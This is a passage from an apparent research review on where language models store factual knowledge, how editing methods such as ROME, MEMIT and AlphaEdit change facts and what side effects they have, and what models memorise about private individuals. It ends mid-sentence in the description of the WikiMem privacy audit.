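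Each of the million entries in this matrix is a sum of 10,000 numbers, one per fact, so no entry belongs to a single fact. Yet anyone who knew the two vectors for Vinkelaar and Delft could subtract their outer product, which would remove her birthplace completely and slightly reduce the noise for everyone else. A fact can therefore be spread over a whole matrix and still be separable from the rest. In a trained model, however, nobody knows the individual terms that add up to the matrix.

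Facts also don't have to be stored in the feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and then give the answer. They proved that it can store all the facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, accuracy stayed almost perfect when they gave one component fewer weights and the other more, provided attention had enough to find the relevant tokens.

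In the attention-only version, the subject retrieves the sum of all its answers, and the relation retrieves the sum of all answers that fit it. "Vermeer" would contribute "Delft" and "painter", while "born in" would contribute "Delft", "Paris" and every other birthplace. "Delft" scores highest because it is the only answer in both sums.

A simplified version of this network learned the relation before the subject. Midway through training, when asked for the capital of France, it gave the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues describe this stage as a form of hallucination. A large model trained on only two mentions of Vinkelaar could be at a similar stage, having learned what kind of answer a birthplace is but not the link between her and Delft.

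### Layers that researchers can swap

The feed-forward construction by Nichani and colleagues needs far more weights than the theoretical minimum. According to Dugan and colleagues, its proven number of weights per fact grows with the twelfth power of log V, whereas the minimum grows with log V. Their own design achieves the best possible growth rate for some sets of vectors. It first converts each subject into a short code for the answer, then expands the code into a full output vector. They find the weights for each number in the code by solving one system of equations for all the facts together, so changing one fact can change weights throughout the layer.

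Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler formula that also reaches the optimal rate. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and the output weights are again a sum over the facts. For an input z, the layer returns approximately

output = v₁(k₁·z)² + v₂(k₂·z)² + v₃(k₃·z)² + …

Here kᵢ is the vector for a whole subject and vᵢ is the vector for its answer, so neither corresponds to a single neuron. Squaring the dot products reduces interference, because a subject with an overlap of 0.5 contributes only 0.25, and one with an overlap of 0.1 contributes 0.01. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, the lead of the right answer over any other is at least

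1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d))

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons and C is a constant. A small lead is not enough inside a transformer, because attention also brings in information from irrelevant tokens and so slightly changes the layer's input. The lead shrinks further when subjects or answers are close together, which in a real model would include people with similar names.

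Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this general type. The proof works for almost any sufficiently large and varied set of inputs, paired with whatever outputs the layer already gives, so it does not single out one set of facts as the layer's contents. It therefore gives little support to the key-value account as a description of what a trained layer stores.

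The swapping experiments are more informative. Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, with a feed-forward layer that already stored those facts. They then replaced this layer with one that stored entirely different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by only about 3%.

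Garcia and colleagues used the same approach to edit 10% of the facts. They trained a new layer on the revised list and replaced the old layer with it. This method scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success on edited facts, unedited facts and reworded prompts. AlphaEdit, the best method that adjusted the existing weights, scored 0.550.

These results show that one layer can hold a whole set of facts that the rest of the network can use. But the researchers made this happen by fixing the layer's weights and training the rest of the transformer around it. Dugan and colleagues also had to fix parts of attention and remove the step that adds the old hidden state to the layer's output. A developer of a commercial model has no such layer, and no complete list of facts from which to rebuild one that leaves out Vinkelaar. Even in these experiments, an individual fact has no place of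 its own within the layer.

### Facts in the subject's vector

The constructions so far treat the subject's vector as an arbitrary label. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let training change the subject vectors too. They found that the vectors could then contain the facts, with the feed-forward layer only selecting the one needed to complete the prompt. They call this geometric memorisation.

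Their construction is easiest to follow with two relations, "born in" (number 1) and "occupation" (number 2). In this example, each possible answer has a code of three numbers, each either 1 or −1. Vermeer's vector contains the code for Delft, then the code for painter, then a zero. The vector for a relation contains only its number. Attention adds the two vectors, and the feed-forward layer then removes every code except the one for the requested relation.

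| | Birthplace code | Occupation code | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer | 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 |
| "Born in" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | |
| After the penalty | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | |

The penalty p is twice the difference between the requested relation's number and the code's own number. The layer replaces each number a in a code with

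ReLU(a − p) − ReLU(−a − p)

When *p* is 0, this returns *a* unchanged. When *p* is 2 or more, both terms are zero because *a* is always 1 or −1. Adding the remaining codes gives (1, −1, 1), the code for Delft. The feed-forward layer does this without storing anything about Vermeer or Delft, and the same layer would work for any other painter.

The codes can be short because each added number doubles how many codes are possible. Telling N answers apart takes at least log₂N numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues use 6·log₂N, which makes the codes different enough for the right one to score highest. With 4,096 answers, each code has 72 numbers. Its dot product is 72 with itself and at most 54 with any other code. A vector that holds R facts therefore needs about 6R·log₂N numbers. For two relations, the total is 145, including the relation number. Doubling the number of people and answers adds six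 numbers per relation.

Every subject still needs its own vector, so the table of vectors grows in proportion to the number of people, and the total number of weights is similar to that of the other constructions.

### What training does in practice

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. When training could change the subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all the facts, and a separate linear map for each relation could read the right answers from the vectors almost perfectly. When the researchers fixed the vectors at random values, the vectors contained no information about the answers, so the network had to store the facts in its other weights. It then needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

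They then tested whether the feed-forward layer had learned particular facts. They froze the trained network, invented random facts, and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode them. Many of the network's answers matched the new facts. The same procedure failed in the networks with fixed random vectors. So the layer had learned to select an answer based on a vector, even for facts it had not been trained on.

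This is the reverse of the swapping experiments, where the facts moved with the layer and the vectors stayed the same. Both results can be right, because a network stores facts in whichever weights training can change. The result by Ravfogel and colleagues is somewhat better evidence about ordinary training, because their network could store facts in either the vectors or the feed-forward layer.

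The account also predicts that when a network runs out of space, the codes begin to overlap and the layer confuses different facts about the same person. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, the network got 59% of the answers right, and 84% of its errors were the right answer to a different question about the same person. In a network with fixed vectors and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. A random guess would produce such an error in 0.37% of cases.

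Questions that combine facts are harder to fit into this scheme. To answer "Where was X's mother's employer born?" in one pass, either X's vector would need room for the answer to every chain of three relations (4,096 answers with 16 relations), or the feed-forward layers would have to do the lookups. If the model writes down the intermediate answers, it avoids this problem because it can fetch the next person's vector at each step.

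Ravfogel and colleagues tested five pretrained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the hidden state at the end of the name into the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first in 58–66% of cases for people and 33–46% for films. In another test, on facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the average was 53–55%, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

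These results fit the geometric account but do not confirm it. They are correlations, because the researchers did not change the hidden states of the pretrained models. The relations for people include gender, language, religion and country of birth, which a probe could often guess from the name. The best layer was usually well above the bottom of the network, so the initial token vectors are not enough for most facts. Lower layers that worked as associative memories could produce the same readable hidden states.

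How the software splits names also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model on about 184,000 sentences, with a separate token for each word. Linear probes on the subject vectors recovered 71% of the answers, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment that used one token for each whole name. A real model would have to build Vinkelaar's vector from several name fragments that she shares with other people, and the weights that combine those fragments would have to supply the link to Delft.

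### Many components for one fact

Superposition means that many facts share the same weights. A single fact may also depend on many components, each supplying only part of the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked for this in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component directly raised or lowered the score of "Italy". They also divided each attention head's contribution between the words it attended to.

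They found four mechanisms, all of which act at the last position in the prompt.

- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers raise many countries, without favouring Italy.

Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer alone, but they all raise the score for "Italy", so it ends up with the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and the network subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of six get a positive total.

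Subject heads often boost facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one boosts "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. But relation heads depend so little on the subject that replacing their outputs with those from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. Nichani and colleagues used theory to design an attention-only network that works in much the same way.

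The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. It also measured only direct effects on the final scores. The feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt do not specifically raise the score for "Italy", but earlier ones may have added "Italy" to the hidden state that the subject heads read. The finding therefore describes how the model retrieves a fact, which could still be stored compactly in lower layers.

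In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how early feed-forward layers look up the sport that an athlete plays. They found no simple part for each athlete. This suggests that even simple facts can be hard to separate, since the case was favourable, with well-known people and few possible answers. The failed search does not prove that no such parts exist.

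Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models store facts as one-way lookups, so the link from a person to a place is separate from the link from the place to the person. They infer this from how the model's components work and call the evidence indirect. If they are right, deleting "Delft" as the answer to a question about Vinkelaar might not remove "Vinkelaar" from a list of people born in Delft.

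### Forcing the layers to be a lookup table

If ordinary feed-forward layers are hard to interpret, developers could train a model whose feed-forward layers are lookup tables by design. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) at Apple did this in *MemoryLLM*, with models of up to about 1.2 billion weights. Each feed-forward layer receives only the initial vector of the current token, instead of a hidden state that contains information from other words. Its output therefore depends only on the token, so the developers can calculate it in advance for all 128,256 tokens and keep the results in a table.

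The restriction makes the model worse at predicting text. With 737 million weights, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size (lower is better). Even with 1.2 billion weights, its perplexity was still 20.9. Assigning about 3/8 of the feed-forward weights to a component that takes the hidden state as input closed most of the gap. Much of the value of an ordinary feed-forward layer seems to come from responding to combinations of words.

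Jaiswal and colleagues also turned down the feed-forward outputs to see which abilities suffered. Halving the outputs cut accuracy on easy school science questions from 52% to 32%, but on questions about everyday physical situations only from 70% to 68%. They conclude that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. The comparison is less clear on some other tests, such as Winogrande, a two-choice reasoning test. The model started at 52% there, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

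MemoryLLM makes part of the model much easier to inspect, but its table has no entry for Vinkelaar. The rows are for tokens, and the fragments of her surname also occur in other names. Tokens with similar meanings also tend to activate similar neurons, and personal names form one such group. Since no feed-forward layer receives her full name, a fact specific to her would have to involve attention or a combination of several rows.

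### Which accounts can be true together?

Several of these accounts could describe different stages of the same process. Early layers could work as associative memories that take the fragments of a name and add facts to the hidden state. The result could be a sum of attributes, as in the geometric account, which would explain why linear relational embeddings can read some of those attributes. Attention heads and later layers could then each add part of the answer. This combined account fits the evidence on subject enrichment and extraction better than any single one.

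The accounts do conflict over what a particular layer does for a particular fact. A layer that only selects from the hidden state cannot be the source of the fact. If thousands of facts share a layer's neurons, switching off a few neurons will not remove just one fact. The accounts therefore lead to different predictions about deleting Vinkelaar's birthplace.

| Account | What one would have to change | Likely side effects |
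|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | A few neurons | Almost none |
| Shared associative memory | Many weights, each by a small amount | Errors about people with similar vectors, unless the change is exact |
| Geometric storage | The part of her vector that encodes "Delft", or the weights that produce it | Few if she has her own vector, more if it comes from shared fragments |
| Additive recall | Several components, possibly in both directions | Damage to other facts that use the same components |
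| Token lookup table | Rows that she shares with other names, and probably attention | Errors about other names with the same fragments |

An extension of the swapping experiments could distinguish between these accounts. Researchers would train two copies of one pretrained model on biographies of the same invented people, giving each copy different facts. They would then exchange one component at a time between the copies and ask both models about the people. If exchanging the feed-forward layers also exchanged the answers, this would support an associative memory in those layers. If exchanging the token vectors did so, it would support geometric storage there. If no single exchange was enough, the facts would depend on several components.

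Researchers could test whether each fact has its own place by training two copies of a model to differ only in one person's birthplace, then looking for the smallest set of weights that, when swapped, changes that answer and nothing else. A very small set would mean that the fact is localised. None of these studies reports such a test on a pretrained model. The test would also have a weakness, because facts learned in a short period of extra training may end up in different weights from facts that appeared twice among trillions of words of training text.

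## Can one fact be rewritten without disturbing others?

Another way to investigate where a model stores a fact is to rewrite the fact and see what else changes. Locate-then-edit methods identify the weights that seem to hold a fact and change only those. The best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues introduced it together with causal tracing.

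### Deriving the edit

Suppose an editor wants to change a model's answer for Vermeer's birthplace to Paris. ROME treats the layer's output matrix W as a linear associative memory. Let k be the vector of all the neurons' memory coefficients at the last token of "Vermeer". The layer's output there is Wk, and the editor needs a different output, v*, that leads the model to answer "Paris".

Meng and colleagues find k by placing 50 short random texts before the name and averaging the coefficients. To find v*, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the output vector step by step until the model completes the prompt with the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Vermeer is a", so that the model still identifies Vermeer as a painter.

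The new matrix is W + ΔW, and it has to satisfy (W + ΔW)k = v*. If r = v* − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the current one, this means

ΔW·k = r

Many matrices meet this condition. ROME uses the one that disturbs other inputs least. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the coefficient vectors that the layer produces on ordinary text. The disturbance is the sum of the squared lengths of ΔW·k₁, ΔW·k₂ and the rest. It depends on these vectors only through the matrix

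C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

which records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

Each row of ΔW is a separate problem. Write one row as a column of numbers d, and let ρ be the matching entry of r. The row adds dᵀCd to the disturbance, and it must satisfy dᵀk = ρ. At the minimum, the slope of the disturbance, 2Cd, has to point along k, because otherwise a small change to d could reduce the disturbance and still satisfy the condition. So d = a·C⁻¹k for some number a, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Substituting this into the condition gives a = ρ/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and stacking the rows gives the ROME edit:

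ΔW = r·kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The denominator is a single number. The numerator is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the edit has rank one.

### How much spills over

Now take a second person, whose coefficient vector is q. The edit changes the layer's output for this person by

ΔW·q = r × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Everyone gets the same change r, scaled by how closely their vector resembles Vermeer's. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and all the vectors have length one, the scaling factor is the dot product k·q. If that is 0.6, the other person gets 60% of the change.

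Suppose the layer outputs two scores, one for Delft and one for Paris, and gives (2, 0) for three people born in Delft. The editor wants (0, 2) for Vermeer, so r = (−2, 2).

| Person | Dot product with k | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer | 1 | (2, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Second person | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.2) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| Third person | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |

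The second person's birthplace has also changed to Paris. The third person's is still Delft, but by a smaller margin, and another edit with the same overlap would change it.

In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces spill-over along directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose the overlap of 0.6 comes from a single direction, which accounts for 0.6 of each vector's squared length, and that C has a 4 for this direction and a 1 for the others. The numerator falls to 0.6/4 = 0.15 and the denominator to 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55, so only 27% of the change spills over. But C is an average over Wikipedia, and Teodora Vinkelaar and her relatives might share a direction that rarely occurs there. C⁻¹ would then do little to reduce the spill-over between them.

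An edit can also affect other facts about the same person. The model processes the name before the rest of the question, so k can depend on words before the name but not on words after it. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, compared k vectors across prompt templates in Llama 3 8B and found them highly similar for the same subject. ROME therefore alters the layer's output for nearly every question about Vermeer, and the model retains its other facts about him only if v* still encodes them. The similarity also means that the weight change can reveal whom an edit was about.

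### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to many facts with a method called MEMIT. It changes the weights by ΔW = R·Kᵀ(C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the coefficient vectors of all the subjects to edit and the columns of R are the changes their outputs need. This minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as imposing the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT treats it as a least-squares goal. In the example with C as the identity, MEMIT would make half the change for Vermeer and pass 30% to the second person. In practice, a setting controls how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It starts with the lowest and recalculates the vectors after each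 one, because a change in one layer affects the input to the next.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects a chosen set of other inputs from the edit. The researchers collect the coefficient vectors of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, find the directions at right angles to all of them (the null space), and restrict the edit to those directions so that it doesn't affect the protected vectors. To protect the second person, the editor would build the edit from k − 0.6q instead of k. Its dot product with q is zero, so the edit doesn't affect that person. But its dot product with k is only 0.64, so the edit has to be 25% larger to change Vermeer's answer, and it may affect unprotected people more. In a real layer, few directions are exactly at right angles to everything in the sample, so the researchers accept directions that are close enough, which makes the protection approximate. In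 later rounds, they add a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

### The original scores

All three methods looked very successful in the first tests, which used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for the ROME paper. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it. The last column shows how often the model still gave the old answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects for which that answer is true.

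| Method and model | Number of edits | New answer preferred | Reworded prompt | Neighbours correct (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | one at a time | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% (78.1%) |
| ROME, GPT-J | one at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
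| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on single edits in GPT-J, but the edited model answered only 10.3% of neighbour prompts correctly, so ROME was much more selective. Editing through knowledge neurons barely worked. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit.

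These scores are generous because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, and need not be what the model would say. A model too damaged to distinguish between the two answers would score about 50% in all three columns. AlphaEdit's neighbour score also fell by more than 20 points. This does not contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers only the inputs in the Wikipedia sample, but it shows that the guarantee leaves much uncovered.

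### When the model has to write the answer itself

Many later studies scored edits with a method called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in a single pass. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have written something else first. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any errors the model would have added after that.

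Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They took 19,249 questions from three standard sets and edited one answer at a time. The edited model then answered freely, and a second language model judged the result. On questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong before editing, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

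This average makes ROME and MEMIT look worse than they were because it includes GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which add new components instead of rewriting weights. Models edited with those two methods often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. ROME succeeded in 58.5% of cases and MEMIT in 55.2%. When the questions were reworded, ROME's success rate was 41.1%. On CounterFact, ROME's success rate in Llama 3 8B was still 87.7%, down from 99.9% with the usual scoring. So ROME can change what a model writes, but much less reliably than the early scores suggest.

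A successful edit may still be shallow. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to change facts, such as the actor Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then asked the models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and the models tended to answer "English". All nine editing methods failed this test on four datasets. Editing with the negated sentence, "is not English", also made the models answer "English" to the ordinary question. Every method did considerably worse when the researchers asked whether the new fact was true or false than when they asked for the fact itself.

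Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from the name to the new word instead of changing the model's knowledge of Darrieux. This is plausible because ROME makes its edit at the last token of the name, before the model processes "is not". The edit therefore pushes the model towards "English" with or without the negation, and any correction has to happen in later layers. How far the edit is responsible for the failure depends on how well the same models handled negation beforehand, since a model that already ignored "not" would fail in the same way.

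### Facts that should have changed too

Editing a model to say that Vermeer was born in Paris does not guarantee that it will also say he was born in France, or include him in a list of painters born in Paris. The ROME paper reports that edits work in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues report the same limitation for MEMIT, with Tim Cook and the post of Apple's chief executive as their example. The limitation follows from the formula, which changes the layer's output for one subject. In the reversed sentence, "Seattle" comes before "the Space Needle" and has a different coefficient vector.

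Edited models often fail on multi-step questions as well. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such models often could not combine the new fact with others. There are at least two likely reasons. First, the editor chose v* to produce "Paris" in answer to one question, and that procedure doesn't require the country to change from the Netherlands to France. Second, a question such as "Where was the painter of *The Milkmaid* born?" doesn't contain Vermeer's name, so the edit has no effect unless the model happens to produce a vector like k in the edited layer while it works out who the painter was.

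Editing one fact sometimes changes related text too, but the new details can be false. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. The edit's effect was not limited to the wording of the prompt, and the model generated false details to fit a medical career.

### Damage from many edits

Small spill-overs add up as a model is edited repeatedly. In the MEMIT paper, ROME worked well for ten edits to the same model but began to deteriorate at 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked GPT-J through a series of individual edits and found that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. A sudden collapse followed, though it came later with MEMIT. Under the realistic conditions that Yang and colleagues used, success rates across methods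 averaged only about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

AlphaEdit was meant to solve this problem, and up to a point it does. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and nearly reproduced its success, rewording and neighbour scores after 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50% in each of the four models they tested. In Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling which requests to refuse. The decline was slower than the collapse Fang and colleagues reported for older methods.

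With AlphaEdit, GPT-J's success rate was 48% after 5,000 edits but 98% after 10,000, even though the edits were cumulative. Suresh and Hariharan say this could be a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation, so it is unclear exactly how many edits AlphaEdit can handle before it breaks down.

The method worked well in Qwen2.5-3B but failed in Gemma 2 2B, which ranked the new answer higher in only 45% of cases. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, and the AlphaEdit formula doesn't account for that. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored about 49%, but in this set-up it hardly distinguished "Paris" from "Berlin" even before the edit, so its score is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

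The edited models also wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, although their probability scores matched the published ones. A fault in how the published code generated text caused part of the problem. Correcting it fixed the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or another fault in the code was responsible.

### Does an edit work best where the fact is?

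Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where an individual fact is, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its own trace is strongest. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time, from layer 1 to layer 28. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

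score = (new answer's probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 20% to 90% scores 0.875, because it achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8 increase. The researchers compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, which they measured by restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

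One might object that there was little for tracing to explain, because the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with four other goals:

- making the model give the answer it had produced when noise hid the subject
- erasing the true answer by lowering its probability
- strengthening the true answer
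- forcing the true answer out of the model when noise hid the subject.

Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation was left to explain. It helped most with the last goal, which has the least practical use and most closely resembles tracing. It made almost no difference to erasure, the goal that matters most for deleting personal data. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for facts whose trace was concentrated in a few layers.

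### Why might the location matter so little?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a large contribution towards "Paris" at layer 6 could outweigh whatever layers 16 to 20 add towards "Delft". In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually makes it work badly.

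The old answer tends to survive an edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices. A ROME edit adds a large rank-one matrix, so they expected to find it among the largest. When they removed the largest few, the model returned to its original answer, judged by its first token, for up to 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. They needed neither the original weights nor any information about the edit.

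This is good evidence that ROME covers up the old fact instead of erasing it. It does not show where the old fact was stored, because removing the edit would bring back "Delft" whether it came from the edited matrix or from ten layers higher up.

Another explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing follows information through the hidden states, while editing shows which weights can change the outcome. The best place to change an answer isn't necessarily where the answer came from. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation, though they still consider tracing informative about the hidden states.

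There is still a case for localisation, however. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed in many layers, and the choice among those layers should matter little. Their experiments also varied the token and the type of layer edited. On average, edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is roughly the location tracing had identified. Edits at other tokens either failed to carry over or affected other subjects, and editing the late attention layers made the model merely repeat the new statement.

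Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the subject's last token as important and that feed-forward layers are better to edit than attention layers. They also tested only two models, neither with more than six billion weights, on short English prompts. But the averages support only a claim about a type of component at a type of position. The same averages could arise if a certain range of layers were convenient for editing any fact, wherever the model holds it. Hase and colleagues have the better evidence on whether tracing can find the layer that holds a particular fact.

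### What a successful edit proves

Nearly all the edits in these experiments inserted falsehoods, such as the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. The success of that edit shows that changing the weights in layer 6 is enough to change GPT-J's answer, and the neighbour scores show roughly how selective the change was. It cannot show that the claim was stored in layer 6, because GPT-J did not hold it anywhere before the edit.

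To conclude that the edited weights had stored the true fact, Seattle, researchers would also have to show that similar edits elsewhere in the model fail and that the old answer is gone after the edit. But ROME worked at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, and Youssef and colleagues recovered most of the old answers. If a developer used ROME to change Vinkelaar's birthplace from Delft to Paris, the model might pass every standard test and still contain the link to Delft, along with a new false statement about her.

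## What do models hold about ordinary people?

Editing Teodora Vinkelaar's birthplace makes sense only if the model has learned it. Most of the evidence on factual recall comes from countries, companies and celebrities, which often appear thousands of times in training data, while Vinkelaar appears twice. Models also make many correct statements about private people, but these can have causes other than the model having learned the fact.

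Suppose a model writes that Vinkelaar was born in Delft. This could be:

- a learned association, which the model picked up from the newsletter or the school page
- a guess, based on her Dutch-looking surname or on something else in the prompt
- an invention, where the model has no useful cue, gives a specific answer anyway and happens to be right.

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, add that a model may combine indirect clues about a person from its training data. They conclude that the output alone cannot show which process produced it.

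Correct guesses can easily outnumber learned associations. If a model has learned the birthplaces of 20 out of 1,000 obscure people and guesses 20% of the rest correctly, it gives 216 right answers, but only 20 of them (9%) reflect anything it learned about the person.

### Email addresses

Huang and colleagues found that models completed email addresses far more often when prompted with the text that preceded them in training than when prompted with the owner's name. To test how many addresses could be guessed, they also gave their largest model five example addresses from the right domain (the part after the @). It completed 37% correctly, while a simple rule based on common address patterns, which had learned nothing about any individual, completed 47%.

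When the prompt imitated a forwarded email, the success rate was 1.24% for addresses in the training data and 0.19% for a similar set that was not. Some of the right answers therefore depended on the training data, although the test cannot separate reciting from association.

Larger models did better mainly with this kind of prompt. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, the success rate with the forwarded-email prompt rose from 1.21% for a model with 2.7 billion weights to 3.31% for one with 20 billion. With a plain prompt, the largest model got only one address right, while a model with 6 billion weights got five. The largest model also completed about 1% of phone numbers.

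A model can leak email addresses even if nobody asks about a particular person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails in its training data. An attacker could collect real addresses this way but could not choose whose. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address.

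All these figures come from models with at most 20 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems. Luo and colleagues also used fairly small models in their more recent work.

### How WikiMem ranks true facts against false ones

Staufer designed WikiMem to test a much wider range of personal facts. It works as follows.

1. Staufer took properties of people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those recorded for at least 100 people. This left 243, including occupation, spouse and blood type.
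2. Each property has a basic sentence, such as "[name]'s occupation is [value]", and ten paraphrases.
3. For each property, Staufer collected 100 values that belong to other people, to serve as false answers.
4. The model reads every sentence with the true value and with each false one. The test records the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sentence. A lower NLL means a more likely sentence.
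5. The test corrects these numbers for what the model would expect of anyone, and for what it would expect of someone with a similar name.
6. If a true value has the best corrected score, that wording counts as memorised.

The similar names are variants of the person's own, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". For each value, the score is

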